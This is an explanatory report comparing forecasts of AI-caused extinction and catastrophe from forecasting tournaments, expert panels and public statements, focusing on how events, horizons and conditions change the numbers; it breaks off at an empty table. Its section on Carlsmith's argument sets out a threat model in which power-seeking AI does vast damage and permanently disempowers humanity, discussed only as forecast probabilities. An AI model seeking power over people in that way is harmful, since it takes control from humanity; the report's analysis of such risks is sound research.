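In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the two groups of eleven "concerned" and "skeptic". The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. The project selected people for their disagreement, so the groups' medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

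Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

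The groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked about severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. This question covers a wider set of events as well as a longer period, including the loss of half the world's population and a large fall in human well-being. The closer medians therefore don't show that the sceptics expect the same disaster as the concerned, only later. The appendix to the full report has the figures needed to vary the event and the horizon separately.

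| Event and period | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned divided by sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Wider set of harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Wider set of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The first two rows have the same deadline but different events. Widening the event cuts the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6, and extending the deadline by nine centuries then cuts it to 1.3. On a ratio scale, the wider event accounts for about three-quarters of the convergence. In percentage points, widening the event increases the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the deadline then reduces it to 10. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about existential catastrophe over a thousand years, so the effect of extending the deadline first is unknown.

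The groups also have different harms in mind. The sceptics' medians for the separate harms by 2100 include 4% for low well-being caused by people misusing AI, 2.5% for low well-being caused by accidents or misaligned AI, and 1% for the loss of half the population. Low well-being means that the median country scores below 4 out of 10 for life satisfaction, compared with 5.7 recently. Such a world would be terrible, but people could recover from it. The sceptics' medians for extinction add up to only about 0.06%. Among the concerned, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the total for the separate harms.

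The longer horizon shows that the two groups differ on timing. For the wider set of harms, the concerned gave 35% before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. If each figure refers to the first such harm, the concerned group's answers imply a hazard of about 0.56% a year this century and 0.05% a year in the next. The sceptics' answers imply about 0.10% a year this century, 0.14% in the next and 0.035% after 2200.

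The sceptics' three figures add up to 39.6%, well above 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues got the 30% from a separate question, where the sceptics' median probability that none of the harms would occur was 70%. These are group medians, which don't have to add up to the overall figure. Adding the periods instead would give the two groups nearly equal totals, 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the other group.

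Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society would be slow to adopt the technology or might decide against it. The two groups' forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI would therefore look similar and be little help in working out when each group expects the danger.

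A forecast can depend heavily on how the forecaster reads the deadline. One sceptic tripled their forecast, from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realising that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. They later lowered it to 0.2% after working out that the economic threshold implied the death of at least about 85% of humanity.

Very small probabilities were also hard to state reliably. One participant entered 0.0000001% by mistake and corrected it to 0.0001%, a thousandfold change. Another moved from 0.000001% to 0.0001% and admitted that the final revision involved "very little in the way of logic". The same person had a good reason for an earlier increase. To be coherent, a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. This participant thought there was about a 50% chance that events in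 the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and realised that their current forecast was therefore too low.

Rosenberg and colleagues checked some answers for coherence by comparing each person's estimate of the overall risk with their estimate of the risk if some other event occurred. They asked people to revise combinations that broke the averaging rule, and only six of 647 sets remained impossible. Careful forecasters can therefore keep conditional and unconditional answers consistent when someone checks them.

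Short summaries can omit that the event being forecast changes along with the time horizon. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* says that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. It lists this figure alongside the XPT's extinction figures of 3% and 0.38%, without explaining that the 30% includes low well-being or that it comes from a different, much smaller group.

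### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

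| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises aren't independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. They are still stronger evidence against the superforecasters' expectations than against the experts'. A general tendency to underestimate technology doesn't explain them, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

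If AI is developing faster than the forecasters expected, the danger they described should come earlier too. A simple way to see the effect is to move each group's extinction hazards ten years closer, a shift chosen only for illustration:

| AI extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, original | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, ten years earlier | 0.015% | 0.10% | 0.45% |
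| AI experts, original | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts, ten years earlier | 0.56% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

The superforecasters' 2030 figure grows about 150-fold, their 2050 figure more than triples, and their 2100 figure rises by less than a fifth. An error about timing therefore has the largest proportional effect on the shortest-horizon forecast. The calculation assumes that arriving sooner does not make AI more dangerous. If an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, all the shifted figures are too low.

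Faster progress alone wouldn't bring the groups' forecasts together, though. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the experts gave 9%. If all of the superforecasters' extinction risk by 2030 depends on AGI, assuming that AGI arrives by then raises their risk from 0.0001% to 0.01%, which is still half of the experts' original figure. The same calculation for 2050, by which the superforecasters gave AGI about a 20% chance, raises their risk from 0.03% to 0.15%. These estimates are rough because they are ratios of medians, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what AI would do after it arrives.

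Superforecasters may already have partly corrected their timelines. The 2026 answers of LEAP's superforecasters imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice what the XPT's superforecasters gave for 2050, though the definitions differ and the forecasters may not be the same people. If the risk doubled with the chance of AGI, the XPT's 0.03% for 2050 would become 0.06%.

The near-term results also don't show whose estimates of extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. That supports using medians for questions about benchmarks or prices, where a group's errors can cancel out, but it is much weaker evidence on whether 0.0001% is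 a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.02%.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the one about Bostrom and AGI could help show which group's timelines were more accurate. The extinction question will add almost no evidence about which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.9999% and the experts gave it 99.98%, so humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

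## Estimates that assume advanced AI has arrived

The XPT's forecasters estimated the risk from AI without assuming anything about how fast it would develop. In the ninth wave of LEAP, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

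The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The estimate for the rapid world stays five times the estimate for the slow world over the century. Between 2050 and 2100, the estimate rises by five percentage points in the rapid world and by one in the slow world. If slow progress only delayed dangerous AI by a decade or two, the slow world would catch up and the ratio would move towards 1. The experts seem to think either that slow progress until 2030 means slow progress for decades, or that AI is much safer when it comes later.

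An estimate that assumes rapid progress isn't necessarily higher than those from other surveys. The XPT's AI experts put the probability at 12% by 2100 without that assumption. They were a small group of AI specialists, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers.

LEAP's panellists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. If that share corresponds to the 2% AI risk, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves just under 5% for other causes. This rough calculation suggests that rapid progress adds AI risk without much changing the risk from other causes, although some panellists argued that AI is now involved in nearly every route to catastrophe.

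The probabilities are far higher for smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. For experts, this implies an unconditional probability of about 31% by 2035.

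### Vote shares and missing scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute says that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. They show how much the experts' estimate depends on the assumption, but the overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

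In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, experts predicted how the panel will vote in 2030 on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average prediction was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The institute first reported these predictions as probabilities. If they are used as the missing weights, and the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is 3.8% to 7.8%.

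The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart a vote and a belief can be. Take a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it if it isn't. For her, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%

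LEAP asked for the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", so the answers can't be read directly as probabilities of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer is 36% if the score penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did, and 20% if it penalises absolute errors. Under the squared rule, an answer of 23% would instead come from someone who thinks rapid progress is only about 4% likely. If she puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% given rapid progress, rapid progress would contribute 0.4 percentage points to her overall risk, compared with 2.3 if the 23% were a probability.

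Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. For these reasons, titotal thinks nobody can be sure which question the panellists were answering.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It argued that a direct forecast would be hard to score because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas the panel's vote will be on record. It also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but a vote share is still not a probability. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

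Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects to the choice of scenarios because panellists had to pick slow, moderate or rapid progress, with no option for stagnation. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and worried that calling it "slow" would raise people's expectations.

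One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The software part of that view looks stronger now. In its report on LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks just over three hours long with 80% reliability. A model that completes 80% of three-hour tasks may well complete half of eight-hour ones.

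The missing option can't directly distort the ninth wave's risk estimates, because panellists didn't have to say how likely each scenario was, but it does affect what the fivefold ratio means. By mid-2026, anyone who took the slow scenario literally had to imagine that software progress was about to stall, so the 2% may be closer to a forecast for stagnation than the label suggests.

### Assuming AGI by 2070

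The XPT itself had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but a follow-up survey did. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, with no accuracy prizes and no discussion between participants. Respondents assumed that AGI had arisen by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. They also answered for transformative AI (TAI), meaning that world output in some year exceeds its earlier peak by 15%. Hadshar compares their medians with the same people's tournament forecasts:

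| Extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and tripled the experts'. Extending the horizon by a century then tripled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts'. The superforecasters seem to expect most of the danger to come long after AGI arrives.

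The same survey also asked how likely AGI and TAI were by 2070, so the averaging rule gives the risk in worlds where they haven't arrived by then. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. For them,

0.225% = 13% × 1% + 87% × P(extinction if no AGI by 2070)

and the missing probability is about 0.11%.

| Group and condition | Chance of the condition by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 if met | Implied extinction by 2100 if not met |
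|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 13% | 1% | 0.11% |
| AI experts, AGI | 20% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters, TAI | 3.8% | 1% | 0.19% |
| AI experts, TAI | 15% | 3% | 1.8% |

Superforecasters consider extinction about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it. The fourfold rise from the unconditional estimate of 0.225% understates this contrast because that estimate already includes worlds with AGI. The last column assumes only that AGI doesn't arrive by 2070, so it still includes the risk that AGI could arrive in, say, 2075 and cause extinction by 2100.

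The TAI rows imply that about 83% of the superforecasters' estimated AI risk and 78% of the experts' comes from worlds where TAI has not arrived by 2070. This is possible because an AI that killed everyone before raising economic growth would never meet the definition of TAI. A world with record growth has also survived long enough to produce it, which is mildly reassuring. That could be why the experts gave a lower risk for TAI than for AGI.

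The calculation works only if the probability of arrival uses the same definition as the conditional risk. In the tournament, a group of about 30 superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 75% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 43% by 2070. Multiplying that by the 1% conditional risk gives 0.43%, nearly twice the 0.225% they gave for all worlds, so the implied risk without AGI would be negative.

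The answers about TAI are hard to reconcile with the answers about growth, even within the follow-up survey. Respondents also gave the probability that growth would exceed the 15% threshold at any time before 2100. That question covers 30 more years than the TAI question and counts growth from any cause, so its probability can't be lower than that of TAI.

| Median in the follow-up survey | TAI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
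|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 23 AI experts | 15% | 5% |

If the same people answered both questions, as the matching group sizes suggest, at least one person in each group broke the horizon rule. The experts' medians differ by a factor of three in the wrong direction. Respondents may have pictured a more familiar and more likely event when they read "transformative AI" than when they read a bare growth figure. The table of implied risks uses the 3.8% and 15% without adjustment, so its TAI rows are less trustworthy than its AGI rows.

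### Extinction from AI or from any cause

The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" assuming AGI by 2070, without naming a cause. Some respondents may have included nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. This is a serious possibility because the medians given AGI, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, equal the tournament's medians for superforecasters and experts on extinction from all causes by 2100, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

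If people did answer for every cause, the right comparison is 1% with 1% and 6% with 6%, so the assumption of AGI did not change the estimates. The match could also be a coincidence. The tournament's 6% comes from experts in several fields, while the follow-up's comes from AI experts only, and both groups favoured round numbers.

The experts' TAI answers are some evidence against this explanation in their case. If their 6% was an estimate for all causes, then so was their 3% for TAI, and they would have to think that explosive growth makes humanity much safer than AGI does. It's simpler to suppose that many of them had AI in mind both times.

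This check isn't possible for the superforecasters, because they gave 1% for both AGI and TAI. Their tournament medians for extinction from nuclear war and natural disasters, plus their medians for pathogens from a post-tournament survey, add up to about 0.09%. Subtracting that from the 1% leaves about 0.9% for AI, still four times their unconditional 0.225%. However, their median for all causes was about half a percentage point higher than the sum of their medians for AI and those other causes. If that half point also belongs in the conditional answer, AI's part is only about 0.4%, less than double the unconditional figure.

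The change of survey could also have raised the answers, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during the follow-up. But on the one question that appeared in both surveys, about growth above 15%, the superforecasters' median moved only from 2.75% to 3%, so there is little sign that they had become more excited about AI in general. The uncertainty about causes matters more, and adding "caused by AI" to the question would easily have avoided it.

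### Six premises or one question

A researcher can also ask for the risk in stages, with each stage assuming the ones before it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment later had superforecasters review the argument and give their own probabilities. These are Carlsmith's original figures and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023:

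| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
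| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, the products are 0.5% and 25%. Assuming that advanced AI has arrived and that alignment is hard therefore widens the disagreement. Some of the remaining gap is about values, because forecasters can't predict whether permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, their product for all six premises would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

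The superforecasters also answered two simpler questions. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Assuming that it does, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% from the six premises. The chain of premises may not explain the lower number, because the two estimates also differ in other ways.

One difference is that the chain ends in 2070, while the direct question runs to 2200. The XPT's superforecasters tripled their conditional risk when the horizon moved from 2100 to 2200. If the same ratio applies here, 2.4% by 2200 corresponds to 0.8% by 2100, so the longer horizon could more than explain the gap.

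The definition of advanced AI has the opposite effect. Carlsmith's first premise sets a lower threshold than AGI, which is presumably why the superforecasters gave it 80% instead of 40%. A higher threshold shouldn't change the total risk if the conditional risk rises enough to offset the lower chance of reaching it. But the direct question leaves out catastrophes caused by systems that fall short of AGI, so this difference alone should make the direct estimate lower.

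The effect of the method is clearest within the chain, where the horizon and definitions stay the same. The median of the superforecasters' overall estimates was 1%, while the product of their median answers to the six premises was 0.2%. A product of medians may not match any individual forecaster's view.

This evidence doesn't show whether going through six premises made individual superforecasters give lower estimates. The survey included a question on whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed from the number they would have given directly. A better test would randomly assign people to estimate the probability of the same event by the same deadline, either through a chain of premises or in answer to a single question.

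### The dispute over long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the journalist Nate Silver's 2015 analysis of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, which listed six stages Trump had to pass. After Trump had passed four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the market price requires something like an 80% chance at one stage and 90% at the next. People who have learned to distrust their own confidence may hesitate to give numbers that high, and anyone who hesitates at every stage can make almost any event look unlikely.

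Small errors in the probability of each premise compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If the true probability of each of six premises is 95% given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 74% chance. Someone who cautiously estimates 85% for each premise gets 38%.

People can also forget to update on the earlier premises. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, each step looks 45% likely, and multiplying 45% three times gives 9%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control. The chance of the second step is then 72%, and the chance of the third, after the first two, is 79%. The correct product is

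45% × 72% × 79% ≈ 26%

Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so the method is sound if people update enough when they assume the earlier premises are true. That is hard to do by intuition, especially when the condition describes a world the forecaster doesn't expect.

A chain of premises can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, an AI might disempower humanity without first doing a trillion dollars of identifiable damage. Defenders reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that a well-chosen conclusion usually implies its premises, so few routes get left out. On this view, the errors come from the numbers people enter, and listing the premises at least lets critics see which number to dispute.

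*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake, inflating a risk by listing many separate ways it could happen and giving each a moderate probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each make disaster 65% likely, but if the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. Support theory predicts both errors if a list of necessary steps reminds people of ways disaster could be avoided.

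The superforecasters seem to have been willing to give confident answers for the last three premises. For example, they gave a 5% chance of disempowerment even after assuming that power-seeking AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage. That figure could be too low because they updated too little on the earlier premises, or it could be what they believe after updating. We can't tell which from the product of the probabilities alone.

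### Early arrival as evidence and as cause

Updating on a condition is right for a forecast but can mislead anyone deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down. AGI arriving by 2035 would mean that AI progress had been fast and had left little time to prepare. It would also suggest that companies had been racing, that governments hadn't stopped them, and that AGI was easier to build than many had thought. A probability of catastrophe conditional on AGI by 2035 reflects all of this, so it doesn't isolate how much making AGI arrive early would change the risk.

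Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world is racing to build AGI and a 70% chance that it is being careful:

| | Racing | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 70% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2035 | 20% | 5% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives later | 10% | 4% |

AGI arrives by 2035 in 28% of cases, and three-quarters of those are in the racing world. The risk assuming early arrival is therefore 75% × 20% + 25% × 5%, or about 16%. Late arrivals mostly happen in the careful world, so the risk assuming late arrival is about 5%. A delay would appear to cut the risk by more than eleven percentage points.

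Now suppose that someone could set the date without changing which world they are in. The chance of racing stays at 30%, so the risk is 30% × 20% + 70% × 5% = 9.5% with early arrival, and 5.8% with late arrival. The delay removes 3.7 points, about a third of the difference between the conditional forecasts. In symbols, with w standing for the kind of world, the forecast is

P(catastrophe | early) = Σ P(w | early) × P(catastrophe | early, w)

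and the risk after forcing an early arrival is

P(catastrophe | do(early)) = Σ P(w) × P(catastrophe | early, w)

Only the weight on each kind of world differs. A real delay may also change the world, for instance if the agreement that delays AGI also reduces racing, and its effect would then be larger than the 3.7 points.

AGI could also arrive early because familiar, easily monitored methods turned out to be enough. That would be reassuring, even though there would be less time to prepare. The difference between conditional forecasts would then understate the harm from speeding up AI development.

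LEAP's panellists gave a causal reason for the higher risk in the rapid world. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But they also treated the scenario as evidence about the present. When nearly half of 2026 was over, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for that year would be $25 billion if AI progress by 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Decisions made after 2026 can't affect that year's losses, but a rapid scenario in 2030 makes it more likely that AI was already advancing quickly in 2026.

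Regulation complicates the comparison further. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A panellist who assumes rapid progress might think such restrictions less likely, because they could have slowed AI down, or more likely, because alarming progress could prompt governments to act. The panellist's estimate of the risk depends partly on which effect they have in mind.

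A deadly AI accident shows the difference between evidence and cause even more clearly. It might reduce later risk by frightening governments into better safeguards, but forecasters could still raise their estimates because it showed that AI was dangerous. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would be informative in this way. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential-risk experts, and wrote 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

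McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to change a forecast, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. One from a forecasting platform about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. The scores depend on how likely each event is as well as how much it would change people's minds, and they come from only eight people. Still, the difference between the two scores fits the pattern in Carlsmith's premises, where superforecasters readily accepted that advanced AI would arrive but doubted that it would lead to disaster.

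Assuming rapid progress can also make forecasts more optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the next wave, the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Here too, part of the difference may come from what else forecasters expect in a world where AI advances quickly.

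### Converting the Future Fund's estimate

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Nick Beckstead, who supplied the starting figures, gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2043 and a 60% chance by January 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, he estimated a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through losing control of it.

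Separate questions suited a contest because an entrant could argue that AGI was coming sooner without saying anything about its danger, or the reverse, and the fund would know which belief had changed. But a reader who wants the unconditional risk has to combine the answers, and Beckstead gave no figure for AGI by 2070.

Hadshar estimates the probability of AGI by 2070 by drawing a straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100. This gives about 39%, which multiplied by 15% makes the risk 5.8%. Beckstead's own description implies a slightly higher risk. He thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in any given year now as in one at the end of the century. If the yearly probability falls steadily by half between late 2022 and 2100 and adds up to 60%, the total by January 2043 is 19.6%, almost exactly his 20%. By January 2070 it is about 41%, which makes the risk 6.2%.

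The choice of curve matters less than the date attached to the result. Hadshar lists the 5.8% as a forecast for 2070, alongside forecasts of extinction by particular dates. But 2070 is the deadline for AGI, and Beckstead set none for the catastrophe. The same beliefs give different answers to other questions:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2070, if it always comes ten years after AGI | 34% × 15% | 5.1% |
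| Catastrophe at any time, from AGI that arrives by 2070 | 41% × 15% | 6.2% |
| Catastrophe at any time, from AGI that arrives by 2100, if later AGI is equally dangerous | 60% × 15% | 9% |

The ten-year delay and the equal danger are this report's own illustrative assumptions. If AGI is safer when it arrives later, the last answer falls towards 6.2%.

This conversion is simpler than the XPT's in one respect, because Beckstead's definition automatically counts AI as AGI if it causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential. Such a catastrophe therefore can't happen without AGI, so the no-AGI term in the averaging rule is zero. The XPT's definition of TAI had no such clause, which left most of the risk in worlds without TAI.

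The Future Fund never finished the contest because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Like the original, it assumed AGI by 2070 and set no deadline for the catastrophe.

Good Judgment's superforecasters had nearly the same view as Beckstead of when AGI would arrive, so most of the gap between their estimates comes from the conditional risk:

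| Forecasters | AGI by 2070 | Risk if so | Deadline for the disaster | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 13% | 3%, extinction | 2200 | 0.4% |
| XPT AI experts | 20% | 7%, extinction | 2200 | 1.4% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 40% | 6%, existential catastrophe | 2200 | 2.4% |
| Beckstead | 41% | 15%, existential catastrophe | None | 6.2% |

The two groups of superforecasters gave overall estimates that differ by a factor of six. Their estimates of the chance of AGI differ by a factor of about three, and their estimates of the risk if AGI arrives differ by a factor of two. Good Judgment's group gave its final answers in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and forecast a broader kind of disaster.

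Forecasts of AGI's arrival have changed again since then. Under LEAP's definition of AGI, its superforecasters' 2026 answers imply a 40% chance by 2047 and 80% by 2100, so their chance for 2070 is between 40% and 80%. If the XPT's superforecasters adopted that range but kept their risks of 1% with AGI by 2070 and 0.11% without it, their unconditional risk of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to between about 0.5% and 0.8%.

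## Public estimates that use different horizons and conditions

Most people encounter estimates of AI risk in posts, interviews and headlines, which often omit the event, the time horizon or the condition. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), agreed with him and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (FOX LA, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, 2026).

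This estimate is unusually complete for public debate. The event is that AI kills all humans, the horizon ends in September 2036, and he states no condition. The only ambiguity comes from his previous sentence, which said that AI "could kill all humans". Axios took the number as the odds of extinction, which is the natural reading. GDN Online reported a chance of more than 10% that AI "could" kill everyone. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does.

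### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post and then restates it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The change may come from Coxon's "end of the decade", since news stories printed that phrase close to Hubinger's. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, uses the phrase "within the decade", which could mean either date.

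Counting to the end of 2030, the new deadline cuts the period from ten years to a little over four. The effect on the risk depends on how it is spread over time:

| Belief | By the end of 2030 | By September 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years, steady hazard | 4.4% | 10% |
| 10% within ten years, no danger before September 2029 | 2% | 10% |
| 10% by the end of 2030, same hazard afterwards | 10% | 22% |

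The second row is probably nearest to Hubinger's view, because GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that might soon improve itself. He said more than 10%, so he may also believe the risk by 2030 is above 10%, but he doesn't say so in his post.

Other retellings left out different parts of the estimate. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gives no time horizon. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) kept the decade but replaced the number with a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a probability of one in a billion.

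Shendruk mainly objects that such figures are hunches with no data behind them. But if a figure reflects only what the speaker believes, anyone who changes its date is reporting a belief the speaker never expressed.

### Numbers without a date

Many of the best-known estimates have no horizon to lose. The table gives some of them as they appeared in the press in 2026:

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Horizon |
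|---|---|---|---|
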